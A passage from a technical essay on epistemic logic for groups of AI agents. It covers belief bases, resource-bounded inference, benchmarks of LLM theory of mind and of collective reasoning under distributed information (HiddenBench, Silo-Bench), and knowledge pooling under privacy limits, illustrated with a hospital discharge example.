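Interpreted systems grow as fast as Kripke models, since 20 messages that may each arrive or get lost already give about a million combinations. They are the natural choice for studying what agents that follow a fixed protocol can learn from messages or from silence. *Relating Knowledge and Coordinated Action* (2016) offers the rule of thumb that a local state should include whatever local information the agent may use when choosing its actions. *Anonymity and Information Hiding in Multiagent Systems* points out that an agent's local state records all its earlier ones in some systems but not in others, so a designer can also model agents that forget.

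### Listing what each agent holds

A belief base is a list of statements that an agent holds, such as "the patient takes drug X" or "the laboratory agent holds that her kidneys are healthy". The designer supplies one list per agent plus the actual facts, and a program computes the relations. An agent considers a state possible if everything on its list is true there. Lorini proved that the same formulas about individual beliefs are valid under this definition as in Kripke models.

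De Lima, Lorini and Schwarzentruber (2023), in *Base-based Model Checking for Multi-Agent Only Believing (long version)*, give the example of a three-member committee voting on three candidates. Each member votes in secret for one candidate but may not vote for a former co-author, so member 1 cannot vote for candidate 1, member 2 for candidate 2, or member 3 for candidate 3. Every candidate with at least one vote gets an interview. In the example, only candidates 2 and 3 get interviews.

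Member 1, who voted for candidate 2, can now work out every vote. Member 3 could not vote for candidate 3, and nobody voted for candidate 1, so member 3 must have voted for candidate 2. Somebody voted for candidate 3, so that must have been member 2. Members 2 and 3 can work out each other's votes but not member 1's. Each member's list contains only their own vote, the results and the rules, so none of these conclusions is on it.

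The votes involve just nine yes-or-no facts, but a state also specifies what is on every member's list, and this brings the number of possible states to $2^{309}$, which has 94 digits. The program never writes them out. It translates the question into one large logical formula and solves that. De Lima and colleagues ran it on a laptop with committees of up to ten members, and also tried a second version in which member 1's list says what is on member 2's list:

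| Members | States | Seconds | States, second version | Seconds, second version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $2^{309}$ | 0.076 | $2^{408}$ | 0.081 |
| 6 | $2^{2076}$ | 0.047 | $2^{2544}$ | 3.066 |
| 8 | $2^{4704}$ | 0.101 | $2^{5648}$ | 90.809 |
| 10 | $2^{8940}$ | 0.248 | $2^{10600}$ | no result |

A simpler program that checked the states one by one solved none of these cases within ten minutes. But the times for larger committees slightly understate the difficulty of the problem, because the statements tested were true only for committees of three, and a program can reject a false statement as soon as it finds one counterexample. In general the problem is PSPACE-complete, which means that it can be solved with a polynomial amount of memory, but every known method can take exponential time.

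Belief bases are the best choice when agents hold many facts and often receive messages that others don't see. The designer models a private message by adding a line to the recipient's list. In a Kripke model, the designer can't delete worlds to model a private message, as they would for a public announcement, because the other agents still consider those worlds possible. Lorini's earlier paper *Rethinking Epistemic Logic with Belief Bases* (2018) argues that explicit lists make it easier to design robots and conversational agents. The main danger is that two lines on a list may contradict each other. No state then makes both true, so the agent rules out every state and counts as believing everything. Pooling the lists of two agents who disagree can have the same effect.

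### Conclusions that nobody has drawn

In all three representations, agents know every logical consequence of what they know, an idealisation that philosophers call logical omniscience. This follows from the definition of knowledge. An agent knows $p$ if $p$ is true in every world it considers possible, so if $q$ is true in every world where $p$ is true, the agent also knows $q$. A logically omniscient agent that knew the rules of chess would know whether White can force a win. Real agents have limited time and memory, and they can know two facts for years without drawing the conclusion that follows from them.

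How much the assumption of perfect reasoning matters depends on what the designer wants to show. If even a perfect reasoner could not deduce member 1's vote, no real committee member can deduce it from the same information, so models of ideal agents are good for showing that something stays secret. They are much less useful for showing that an agent is competent, because "the agent knows that the drug is dangerous" may mean only that the agent could have worked this out.

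Belief bases distinguish explicit beliefs, which are on the list, from implicit ones, which follow from the list, but they don't specify which conclusions an agent will actually draw. The logic L-DINF addresses this by treating each inference as an action that uses resources. Each agent has a long-term memory for background knowledge, where omniscience still holds, and a working memory for the beliefs it is currently using (Costantini 2021, *Epistemic logics for modeling group dynamics of cooperative agents*). A belief enters working memory only through a mental action. *Preference Management in Epistemic Logic L-DINF* (Costantini, Formisano and Pitoni 2023) lists five such actions. An agent can take in something it has perceived, join two beliefs into one, draw a conclusion with a rule from long-term memory, draw one with a rule from working memory, or drop a belief that the rest of its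 information rules out.

Suppose an agent believes that the patient takes drug X and that her kidneys are failing, and its long-term memory contains the rule that a patient is in danger if both are true. Joining the two beliefs uses none of the agent's budget, but applying the rule uses, say, 12 units. The agent does not believe that she is in danger until it has applied the rule. If it has only 5 units, it will never reach that belief alone.

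A group can help. Group $G$ can carry out an inference $\alpha$ at a given moment under this condition:

$$\text{some } j \in G \text{ can perform } \alpha \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{C(j,\alpha)}{|G|} \le \min_{h \in G} B(h)$$

$C(j,\alpha)$ is the number of units agent $j$ needs to make the inference, and $B(h)$ is the budget of member $h$. At least one member must be able to make the inference, and every member's budget must cover an equal share of the units needed. The agent in the hospital can reach its conclusion with two colleagues who have at least 4 units each.

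In Costantini's example, three friends renovating a cottage have budgets of 11, 21 and 20. The cost of deciding to do each job is 18 for buying the materials, 15 for the roof, 3 for the carpet and 20 for the walls. The first friend wants to buy the materials but doesn't have enough, so each friend pays 6, leaving 5, 15 and 14. Each then pays 5 for the roof, leaving 0, 10 and 9. The second friend pays for the carpet alone and has 7 left. The three now have 16 between them, which is not enough for the walls, so the renovation fails.

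It was bound to fail, since the four jobs cost 56 and the friends had only 52. With equal shares, the three also can't share any cost once the first friend has nothing left, however much the others have. Costantini presents equal shares as one policy among several, and a designer whose agents have unequal budgets should probably choose another.

The logic also leaves some problems unsolved. The group provides the budget for an inference but not its premises. A member gains the conclusion only if it already believes the premise, so if the kidney result is in another agent's working memory, a larger budget won't help. The logic also assumes that the whole group has common knowledge of each inference as soon as one member makes it, which unreliable messages can't achieve. And some omniscience remains, because an agent that believes a statement automatically believes every statement it knows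 to be equivalent. For example, if it knows that the patient weighs 70 kg and believes that her dose is 10 mg per kg, it automatically believes that her dose is 700 mg.

### Whether language models have such beliefs

The budget has a plausible counterpart in language models, many of which write out intermediate steps before they answer and use computing time for each one. The counterpart of the beliefs is less clear. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which Zhu and colleagues gave two small models stories about a character who misses a change, such as someone moving the chocolate while he is out. Simple classifiers trained on the models' internal activity could identify what the character believed separately from what was true. So these models represent the difference, at least in such stories, but they may not use it reliably. The same work reports that leading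 models match people on many tests of this kind but that small changes to the format can disrupt their performance. Even when a model's answer about someone's belief is correct, its actions don't always fit that belief.

Gabay, Stanovsky and Peterfreund (2026), in *Beyond Memorization*, tested whether models work out what people know or just recognise a familiar puzzle. They wrote 1,400 puzzles with the same logic as the muddy children puzzle, using seven stories. Three of the stories were classics that the models had probably seen in training. The other four were new. In one, gymnasts each know which of the others have reached a final but not whether they have themselves.

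In half of the puzzles, each of ten participants sees everyone but themselves, and a short formula gives the answer. If $k$ children are muddy and the father says that at least $q$ are, the muddy ones know in round $k-q+1$ and the clean ones a round later. In the other half, each participant sees a random selection of the others. No formula covers these cases, so the solver has to delete worlds round by round. The language model played one participant and had to say "yes", "no" or "I don't know" in the first round in which it had enough information to be sure. The scores below measure how well each model identified the "yes" and "no" cases, with 1 as a perfect score:

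| Model | Full view, classic story | Full view, new story | Partial view, classic story | Partial view, new story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 (235B, thinking) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| GPT-5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.34 | 0.56 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.28 | 0.08 |

Scores changed little when the puzzles were given new stories, as long as every character could see all the others. Every score fell sharply when characters could see only some of the others, which is the normal situation in a group of agents. Gabay and colleagues conclude that the models mostly matched the puzzles to a familiar pattern. They acknowledge that the puzzles with partial views are also harder, so the test doesn't fully separate unfamiliarity from difficulty. Still, the puzzles are small. In each one, the announcement is that at least eight of the ten characters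 have the property in question, which leaves only 56 possible worlds, and an ordinary program can go through those almost instantly.

"I don't know" was never the right answer on this test, and GPT-5-nano's score of 0.08 is so low that it presumably gave this answer often. In a hospital, an agent that is too cautious is better than one that is confidently wrong. Gabay and colleagues also left five of their nine models, including Claude Opus 4.6, out of the main results because they scored between 46% and 52% even on the original puzzle, about what guessing would give. These low scores may partly reflect the prompt's format, which asked for the answer before the explanation and probably hurt any model that did not reason before it began to answer.

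Newer models also have trouble with nested beliefs. A first-order question is about where Ann thinks the chocolate is, and a fourth-order question is about where Ann thinks Bob thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks it is. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (2026) tested four leading models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, and focused on questions that a model can't get right by answering a simpler one. Average accuracy fell from 73.5% at first order to 20.0% at fourth order. GPT-6 Sol did best, but its accuracy still fell from 92.0% to 32.5%. People scored 6.7% at fourth order, though they could not reread the stories, so the fourth-order scores don't show that the models lack an ability most people have. The first-order result is more worrying for a designer, because agents constantly need to know what another agent believes, and the models got about a quarter of these questions wrong on average.

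### Using logic to check a model's reasoning

*DEL-ToM* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) uses dynamic epistemic logic to choose among a model's answers. This logic describes an event by listing what may have happened and which of these possibilities each agent can't tell apart. Public announcements are the simplest case. Each world after the event pairs an old world with something that could have happened in it. An agent can't tell two pairs apart if it could distinguish neither the old worlds nor what happened in them. This handles private messages, though it can multiply the number of worlds.

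Wu and colleagues generated 20,000 short stories about people who move objects and leave rooms, and a program based on this logic computed the correct beliefs at each step. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, wrote out reasoning about the same stories, some of it incorrect. The researchers used the computed beliefs and the written reasoning to train a second model, the verifier, to judge single steps of reasoning. To answer a new question, a small model writes up to 1,024 solutions. The verifier scores each solution, the scores of solutions that reach the same answer are added together, and the answer with the highest total is chosen.

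The average accuracy of Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters rose from 47.4% to 81.0%, and its accuracy on fourth-order questions rose from 36.8% to 75.0%. The average for Qwen3 with 4 billion parameters rose from 75.1% to 84.5%. A plain majority vote among the solutions did not help, so the gains came from the verifier. But the training stories came from the same generator as the test stories, and the researchers report the best of four ways of combining the scores for single steps. On stories that people had written for another study, Qwen3 with 8 billion parameters improved only from 84.8% to 88.8%. In one set-up, the verifier lowered this model's accuracy on questions about where the object really was from 96.5% to 80.0%. The labels are also correct only under fixed rules about trust, such as the rule that listeners believe a speaker who left the room after they did.

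In *Mind the Perspective*, Lei, Hu and colleagues (2026) had a language model keep explicit records of what each person believes. To find out where Elizabeth thinks Isabella thinks an object is, their method first builds Elizabeth's version of the story from what she could observe, assuming that her other beliefs stay the same. It then builds Isabella's version from Elizabeth's in the same way. The answer is the object's location in this last version. On 400 questions up to fourth order, GPT-5.4 improved from 77.75% to 100%, but produced 11 times as much text. It scored 97.5% on a different test, in which people join and leave conversations. Its errors there came mainly from misjudging who had heard what, such as assuming that a latecomer had heard the whole conversation.

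The method treats anything missing from a person's version as false. A hospital agent that had never seen a patient's allergy record would therefore count as believing she has no allergies. A designer who uses the method should add a third value for "unknown".

### Reading knowledge from logs

The software that connects a group of AI agents can log every message, file and tool result each agent receives, so the designer can avoid mistakes about who heard what. The designer treats each agent's log as its local state. If an agent sees only the latest part of a long conversation, its local state should contain only that part. The agent then knows whatever is true in every run of the system that would have given it the same local state. *Verification of agent knowledge in dynamic access control policies* (2014) applies the same kind of model to permissions, with each agent's local state representing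 the information it has direct access to.

This is safer than asking the agents what they know, since language models often misjudge the limits of their own knowledge. But the log shows only what an agent was in a position to know. An agent that has received both the prescription and the test result may still have missed the danger. One remedy is to require it to write "no dangerous combinations found" or "dangerous combination found" in a shared file before the group can book a discharge. The log then shows whether the agent has stated a conclusion, although the conclusion may be wrong.

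An agent may also know things from training that do not appear in the log. For example, a model may have learned in training that drug X harms the kidneys, so the agent may know this even if the log never mentions it. The log is a much better guide to whether the agent knows a particular patient's test results, which the model is unlikely to have seen in training. Finally, a log records what an agent was told, and this counts as knowledge only if it was true.

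### Probabilities, learned models and the logician's reply

Knowledge in the strict sense doesn't take into account how likely each of the worlds an agent can't rule out is. Suppose one agent puts the chance of kidney failure at 1% and another puts it at 50%. Neither agent knows whether the kidneys are failing, but they should act very differently. Medical tests also have error rates, so an agent that relied only on strict knowledge would know very little about any patient. Game theorists deal with this by giving each player probabilities for the facts, for the other players' probabilities, and so on. They call these structures type spaces, and Lorini credits them to John Harsanyi.

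Another option is to give up explicit worlds and train a model to predict what other agents believe or will do. Such a model can work directly from ordinary language, without anyone listing the facts in advance. Explicit records of nested beliefs can also become unmanageable. *Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that stores a separate graph for what Bob believes, for what Bob believes Alice believes, and so on. The memory it uses grows exponentially with the depth of the nesting.

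A logician can reply that probabilities don't remove the need to decide which worlds are possible, and that nobody has good probability estimates for many of them. Knowledge does not depend on these estimates. *Epistemic-Probabilistic Model for Guarded Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* proves that, under certain conditions, changing the probabilities never changes which of its guards' knowledge conditions hold, as long as every possibility keeps a probability above zero. A guard that checks whether the prescribing agent knows the patient's allergies gives the same result whether allergies are common or rare. The results with partial views show that a learned model can do almost perfectly on one kind of puzzle and very badly on a closely related kind.

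The same theorem shows the problem with relying on knowledge alone. If there is a one-in-a-billion chance that the laboratory swapped the samples, the agent doesn't know the result, and a strict guard will block the discharge. In practice the designer will leave this possible world out of the model, which is an unrecorded judgement about its probability. It is better to use knowledge conditions only for questions that can be answered from a log, such as whether the prescribing agent has received the allergy record, and to use probabilities for questions such as whether the patient's kidneys will recover.

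## Pooling knowledge that is spread across agents

The hospital agents had distributed knowledge of the danger, but distributed knowledge is only what a group could know. A designer can calculate it from a model, but has to run tests to find out what the group actually knows after its members have talked.

Psychologists have studied this gap in human groups since the 1980s, using tasks called hidden profiles. In these tasks, the facts that everyone has favour a wrong option, but members can find the right one by combining the facts that each of them alone has. Groups tend to discuss what everyone already knows, and often choose the wrong option. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2026) turns such tasks into HiddenBench, a test for language models.

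### The evacuation task

In one task, four agents play the leaders of a village threatened by a flood. They must choose between West City, East Town and North Hill, and all four agents receive the same seven facts. A bridge leads to West City, where the hotels are ready with supplies. A tunnel leads to East Town, which offers shelter and volunteers. A driveway and walking trails lead to North Hill, but a mudslide has blocked the trails, and the school that would serve as a shelter lacks privacy. Based on these facts, North Hill looks like the worst choice.

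Each agent also has one private fact:

| Agent | Private fact |
|---|---|
| 1 | The river is just below the bridge |
| 2 | A dam upstream is about to release water |
| 3 | A supply truck was heading for the tunnel |
| 4 | A massive fire is blocking the supply truck |

The first two facts together mean that the bridge is about to flood, and the other two mean that the tunnel is blocked. That leaves North Hill, by the driveway. No single fact rules out a destination, and the first might even reassure someone who planned to use the bridge.

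To model this, let each private fact be a statement that may be true or false. Four such statements give 16 possible worlds, and in the actual one all four are true. Each agent knows only its own statement, so it starts with eight worlds open. If the agents announce their facts in order, the numbers fall as follows:

| Facts announced | Worlds left in the model | Open to agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Agent 4 |
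|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 16 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 1 | 8 | 8 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 and 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| all four | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Agent 4 knows the answer after the third announcement because it already has the last fact. The others need all four announcements. The bridge is unusable in four of the 16 worlds and the tunnel in four, but both are unusable in only one, so the other agents can't rule out both wrong destinations until they hear the last fact.

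Repeating a shared fact deletes none of the 16 worlds, because the fact is true in all of them. If the agents only tell each other about the hotels in West City, they stay in the first row of the table however long they talk.

### How groups of language models did

HiddenBench has 65 tasks. Li and colleagues wrote three and adapted five from studies of human groups. They had GPT-4.1 write 200 more, then tested each on GPT-4.1 agents that could not talk to each other. They kept the 57 tasks on which the agents chose correctly at least 80% of the time when they had all the facts, and at most 20% of the time when each had only the shared facts and its own private facts.

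Li and colleagues then tested 15 models from four companies, running every task ten times. After discussion, 30.1% of the agents chose the right option on average. Single agents that had all the facts from the start chose it 80.7% of the time. The best groups ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro and reached 67.1%, against 98.1% for the same model with all the facts. Groups running on Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 55.0%. Discussion made no difference to GPT-5-nano, and GPT-5 with minimal reasoning scored 75 points lower in a group than alone with all the facts. Neither a model's size nor its score with all the facts reliably predicted how well it would do in a group.

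People also find such tasks hard. Li and colleagues gave the three tasks they had written to 96 people in groups of four, who chatted for 15 minutes and were paid extra for correct answers:

| | Before talking | After talking | With all the facts from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 12.5% | 38.5% | 60.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.8% | 23.3% | 73.3% |

The people were worse than GPT-4.1 at using a full set of facts but better at getting the facts out of each other. The size of the difference is uncertain because there were only 24 groups.

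These scores don't measure how often an ordinary team of agents goes wrong, because every task was designed so that the shared facts are misleading. When the shared facts point to the right answer, a team can reach it without pooling. But a designer usually can't tell in advance which kind of case the team will meet.

### Why the facts stay hidden

To find the cause, Li and colleagues changed one thing at a time for GPT-4.1 on three of the tasks:

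| Change | Correct after discussion |
|---|---|
| None (15 rounds of discussion) | 23.3% |
| 5 rounds | 10.8% |
| 20 rounds | 13.3% |
| Agents told to reason step by step | 22.2% |
| Agents told that their information differs | 36.7% |
| Agents told to share all their information | 46.7% |
| One agent of the four told to dissent | 49.2% |
| An extra agent summarises the discussion each round | 10.0% |
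| Every agent has to disclose all its facts in the first round | 96.7% |

The last row shows that the agents could combine the facts once they had them. The summaries didn't help, so forgetting was probably not the problem either. A summary can include only what someone has already said. Li and colleagues conclude that agents fail to consider what others may know and have not mentioned. They settle on whatever the shared facts suggest, without asking what else the others know. Agents in groups running on the better models did ask. They also remarked when a fact was new to them and gave reasons when they disagreed.

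The 16-world model makes this failure look stranger than it is. In the model, it is common knowledge that each agent knows something the others don't, so a sensible agent would ask. But the standard instructions in the test don't mention that the agents have different information. A faithful model would add worlds in which everyone has the same list of facts. The weaker agents act as if they believed that one of those worlds was actual, and an agent who believes that has no reason to ask.

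The failure may also come partly from the instructions, which tell each agent to keep its messages to one or two sentences. In the evacuation task, each agent has eight facts in random order, with no sign of which one is private. A group could work through them all over several rounds, but an agent that has to be brief will naturally start with the facts that seem most important, and the task is designed to make the shared facts seem important.

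Adding agents did not help. Discussion raised accuracy by 35 points in groups of three but by less than one point in groups of seven. The trend is rough, because each group size had its own tasks (only five for each of the larger sizes) and groups of six did better than groups of five. People often add agents to bring in more information, but here the agents did not share much of the extra information.

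The conference version of *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning* adds a remedy, which is to require each agent to bring up new facts and challenge the group's leading guess. This closes much of the gap for several families of models.

### Newer models, and who should speak

Most of the models in HiddenBench date from 2025, and newer ones do better. Ruan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BASIS*, ran all 65 tasks with eight rounds of discussion and a fixed speaking order. Groups running on Qwen3.8-27B got 67.4% right, and groups running on DeepSeek-V4-Flash got 71.5%. They then added a paragraph to the prompt telling each agent to consider what evidence each of the others might have or lack, and to use this when deciding what to ask or say. Both scores rose by about eight points. The added paragraph produced some of the habit that Li and colleagues found missing.

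*Consilience* (Babu, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) changes who speaks without changing the agents' habits. After each message, a controller asks every agent how likely it thinks each option is, and estimates whether the message contained anything new. It then makes one of four requests. If the group is confident without much new evidence, the controller requests a challenge to the leading option, and if the agents disagree, it requests an explanation. Both of these requests go to the agent whose view is furthest from the group's average. If the discussion has become repetitive, the controller asks the agent that has said least for a fact that nobody has mentioned. Otherwise, it asks that agent to contribute what it knows.

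Averaged over 12 models, accuracy on HiddenBench rose from 26% with a fixed speaking order to 83% with this controller. Single agents that had all the facts scored 13 points lower than the controller. Removing the general request to a quiet agent lowered accuracy the most. On a second set of tasks, about planning group travel, the gain was smaller, from 50% to 67% with the best version of the controller.

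The full method takes a lot of computation because, before each message, it can try out all four requests and compare the results. This check gives a statistical guarantee that the chosen request is nearly the best available at that step, as measured by the controller's own score for the state of the discussion. It does not guarantee that the group's answer is right. The check also seems to add little. On the same 12 models, the simple rules scored 83% with it and, by the figures in the appendix, about 82% without it, so a designer could reasonably start with the rules alone.

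With a fixed speaking order, groups running on DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 71.5% in Ruan and colleagues' test but only 38.4% in Babu and colleagues'. This gap presumably comes from some difference in how the researchers ran or scored the discussions. It is much larger than the gain from the extra instruction, so all these numbers are best read with caution. Neither team ran the benchmark on the strongest closed models of 2026.

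### When the group has to compute the answer

The facts in HiddenBench are few and easy to combine. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Silo-Bench*, tested groups on 30 tasks in which each agent holds an equal share of some data and every agent has to give the answer for the whole. In the easiest tasks, such as finding the largest number, one agent can collect a short result from each of the others. In the middle group, such as running totals, each agent mainly needs to hear from its neighbours. In the hardest, such as sorting a long list, any agent's data may affect any part of the answer. Three models, six group sizes and three ways of communicating made 1,620 experiments. The best model, DeepSeek-V3.1, succeeded in 36.9% of cases overall:

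| Tasks | 2 agents | 10 agents | 50 agents | 100 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest | 85.0% | 68.7% | 38.1% | 40.6% |
| Middle | 61.7% | 28.3% | 17.4% | 14.3% |
| Hardest | 36.2% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Larger groups also had more data to process, so Liu and colleagues gave the same data to single agents for comparison. With GPT-OSS-120B, a single agent solved 26.7% of the hardest tasks at the size meant for 50 agents, while a group of 50 solved none.

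Liu and colleagues conclude that agents communicate well but can't combine the information they collect. The agents did organise themselves sensibly. When looking for the largest number, for instance, nearly all of them sent their results to the same agent without being told to. But the most common failure, in 37% of the runs that Liu and colleagues classified, was that an agent answered before it had heard from enough of the others, which is another failure to pool information. One agent answered after contacting 28 of 100 agents. In 29% of the runs an agent had all the data and still computed the wrong answer, and in 30% the agents ended up with different answers (some runs had more than one problem). So the agents did have difficulty combining the data, unlike in HiddenBench, but this explains only some of the failures.

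Software can prevent the premature answers because it has a count of the agents and can refuse to accept an answer until each one has reported. *When 20 Agents Fail to Sort* (2026) also found that success dropped sharply as groups grew. Agents did better with a package of changes, one of which was to exchange a description of their data at the start.

### What the agents must disclose

Requiring every agent to disclose everything works when each has eight facts but is impractical when one has a patient's complete records. A designer therefore needs to know what an agent can safely leave out.

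Agents that exchange conclusions instead of facts can fail to pool what they know. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026) gives an example in which one agent knows which of two connectors a customer ordered, and another knows which one the customer received. If both types are equally likely, each agent correctly puts the chance of a match at 50%, whatever it has seen. "I think the chance is 50%" is therefore true in all four possible worlds, so announcing it rules none of them out. Announcing the types leaves only one. In a larger version with 60 combinations of orders and products, exchanging probabilities gave the right answer 44 times, and exchanging the specifications gave it all 60 times.

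Chu and Shen measure what such reports lose:

$$\Delta_P = R^*(P^*) - R^*(U)$$

$U$ is everything the agents have observed, and $P^*$ is the list of probabilities they would report if they calculated perfectly. $R^*$ is the lowest average error possible using the information in brackets. For the connectors, the loss is the whole difference between guessing by coin toss and knowing the answer. The loss is zero when the agents' observations are independent given the true answer, as with three sensors that each misread a machine's state 30% of the time for unrelated reasons. The group can then calculate the correct joint probability from the separate ones, as long as it counts shared evidence only once.

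Recommendations can be as uninformative as the 50% estimates. If agent 1 in the evacuation task would recommend East Town whether or not the river was high, the other agents learn nothing about the river from its recommendation. A group that only votes can therefore agree unanimously on the wrong answer even when its members have all the facts they need between them.

When one agent has too much to send, it helps if another first says what it needs. In a second experiment by Chu and Shen, one agent had an error code and another had a manual with 16 or 64 entries, and they could exchange only a short message's worth of text. When the manual's holder had to send entries without knowing the code, the group answered 74 of 100 questions correctly. When the other agent sent the code first, the group answered all 100 correctly. Asking made no difference when the manual's holder already knew the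 code, or when it could compress the whole manual into one message. With 1,024 entries, the full compressed manual arrived, but the agent reading it made mistakes in three of 25 cases until the researchers allowed it more reasoning. Asking also helps only if the agent includes the code in its message. Gemma, a smaller model, left out the code in 32 of 50 exchanges and did no better with this method than without it.

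This suggests that, in the hospital, the prescribing agent should announce which drug it plans to give before the agent with the records decides what to send. If each agent were simply told to report "anything relevant", the records agent would have to guess what the others are planning.

A correct answer is weak evidence that the pooling worked. *Right Answers, Wrong States* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared groups of agents to a system that had all the information, using cases from healthcare and disaster response. Even when every fact was reliable, spreading the facts across agents made the group's final picture of the situation about 34% less complete, while correct answers fell by only 7% to 12%. The missing facts didn't matter for the question at hand, but they might matter for the next one. A designer should therefore also check which facts ended up in the shared record.

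### Which agents add nothing

If every extra agent makes pooling harder, it is worth knowing which ones the group could do without. Baltag and Smets give a formula for this. They write $A \preceq B$ to say that group $A$ knows at least as much as group $B$ when each group pools its information, and define it as follows:

The formula $A \preceq B$ is true at a world $w$ exactly when $B$'s pooled information at $w$ leaves open every world that $A$'s does.

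The symbol points towards $A$ because $A$ knows at least as much as $B$ and so has no more open worlds. If $A \preceq B$, adding $B$ to $A$ rules out no further worlds. In the coin example, Alice and Bob together know at least as much as Charles in every world, so Charles adds nothing once they have pooled their knowledge. Likewise, Alice adds nothing once Bob and Charles have pooled theirs, and the group can drop any one of the three without losing knowledge, but not two.

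In the evacuation task, every agent is needed, since no three of them know the fourth one's fact. Now add an inspector who knows only whether the bridge will be usable. Agents 1 and 2 together always know at least as much as the inspector. In the actual world, the inspector also knows as much as they do, because the bridge is about to become unusable, which happens only if both of their facts are true. But if the dam were not about to release water, the inspector would know that the bridge was safe without knowing why, and would know less than the pair. A designer who wants to remove an agent therefore has to check that the remaining agents together know at least as much as that agent in every world of the model, because nobody knows in advance which world is actual.

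The comparison can also be too strict, because the operator compares everything two groups know, while a designer may care about only one question. For example, to choose a destination, the group only needs to know whether the bridge is usable, so the inspector could replace agents 1 and 2 in every world, despite sometimes knowing less than they do. An agent that adds no knowledge may also be worth keeping as a check on the others, if one of them might be wrong.

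An agent with both kinds of introspection, as in the S5 models used here, always knows whether it knows at least as much as another. Suppose that Alice knows at least as much as Bob. Then every world she considers possible is one that Bob also considers possible, and in S5 each agent's set of possible worlds is the same at all of these worlds. The comparison therefore holds at all of them, so she knows that it holds. A similar argument shows that if it fails, she knows that it fails. The result also applies to a group that has pooled its information, so an ideal group can always tell whether an outsider might have something to add. Without negative introspection the argument fails, and an agent may not realise that somebody else could help, much like the groups in HiddenBench that agreed too early.

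### When the agents' beliefs contradict each other

Beliefs, unlike knowledge, may contradict each other when agents pool them. Suppose that three hospital agents believe the following:

| Agent | Beliefs |
|---|---|
| Laboratory | Her kidneys are failing |
| Records | Her kidneys are healthy; she is allergic to penicillin |
| Pharmacy | She takes drug X |

No world makes all of this true. Plain distributed belief, which pools what the agents believe, therefore has the same fault as a contradictory belief base, in that the group counts as believing everything, including that the discharge plan is safe. A rule such as "discharge the patient if the group believes that the plan is safe" would lead to her discharge because two agents disagree about her kidneys.

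Cautious distributed belief fixes this by pooling beliefs only within subgroups whose beliefs can all be true together and which no other member could join without a contradiction. The whole group believes a statement only if every such subgroup does. Here the two subgroups are the laboratory with the pharmacy and the records with the pharmacy. Both believe that the patient takes drug X, so the group believes it too. They disagree about her kidneys, so the group has no belief either way, and the rule now blocks the discharge.

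The drawback is that the group also stops believing in the allergy. No agent disputes it, but the laboratory and the pharmacy have no information about it, and one of the two subgroups leaves out the records agent. Losing an undisputed allergy because of an unrelated disagreement about kidneys is clearly dangerous. If the designer has a list of what each agent believes, the same method can work with statements instead of agents. It then takes every largest set of statements that can all be true together. There are again two sets, one with the failing kidneys and one with the healthy ones. Both contain the allergy and the drug, so the group keeps both beliefs.

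A graded version also says how strongly the group believes something. One way to define it is to pool all the statements and ask how many of them would have to be false for $p$ to be false:

$$s(p) = \text{the fewest pooled statements that are false in any world where } p \text{ is false}$$

In the example, one of the two statements about the kidneys is false in every world, so every $s(p)$ is at least 1 and a score of 1 is uninformative. The allergy scores 2, because in a world without it, both the statement that she has the allergy and one of the kidney statements are false. Drug X also scores 2. "Her kidneys are failing" and "her kidneys are healthy" each score 1. If a nurse's agent also reports that her kidneys are failing, and the group counts that report separately, the score for "her kidneys are failing" rises to 2 and the score for "her kidneys are healthy" stays at 1.

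This lets the group favour one side of a dispute, which the cautious version never does. But it counts every statement equally, so it counts the same evidence twice if the nurse's agent merely read the laboratory's report. A designer can give statements different weights, but someone then has to decide how much weight an old record should get against a new test. For a decision that could kill the patient, the cautious version, applied to statements rather than agents, seems the better default. The group can then send someone to check the kidneys.

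### When some facts must stay private

All these methods assume that agents are allowed to tell each other everything, which is often not true in a hospital. Suppose that a patient takes lithium for bipolar disorder, and only a psychiatric agent is allowed to know this. The prescribing agent plans to give her ibuprofen, which can raise the lithium in her blood to a dangerous level. The agents have distributed knowledge that the plan is dangerous, but the obvious way for them to learn this would reveal her diagnosis.

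A logic of permissible knowledge pooling therefore has to separate what a group could know from what it could know by sharing only what its members may share. It adds to the model a record of which statements each agent may tell which others. One way to define the result for a recipient $a$ is:

World $v$ remains possible for agent $a$ at $w$ exactly when $w R_a v$ and every statement that another member knows at $w$ and may tell $a$ is true at $v$.

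What $a$ can learn in this way includes at least what it already knows and at most the whole group's distributed knowledge. If it includes the danger, the group can protect both the patient and her secret. Otherwise, $a$ can't learn of the danger within the rules, and somebody has to change the rules or the plan.

Let the psychiatric agent have permission to say "ibuprofen is dangerous for this patient", but not to mention lithium. Suppose also that ibuprofen is dangerous for only two possible reasons, lithium and kidney disease, and that the psychiatric agent knows about both. There are four worlds:

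| Lithium | Kidney disease | Ibuprofen dangerous | Still open after the warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | yes |
| yes | no | yes | yes |
| no | yes | yes | yes |
| no | no | no | no |

The warning deletes only the last world. The prescribing agent now knows that the plan is dangerous, but it doesn't know that she takes lithium, because she doesn't take it in one of the remaining worlds.

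But if the prescribing agent has already seen test results showing that her kidneys are healthy, it could rule out the first and third rows before the warning arrived. Only the second is left, and the same permitted sentence has revealed her diagnosis. A filter that searches messages for forbidden words would have let it through. The designer has to check what the recipient would know afterwards, with a requirement such as

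$$[\mathit{danger}!]\,\neg K_a\,\mathit{lithium}$$

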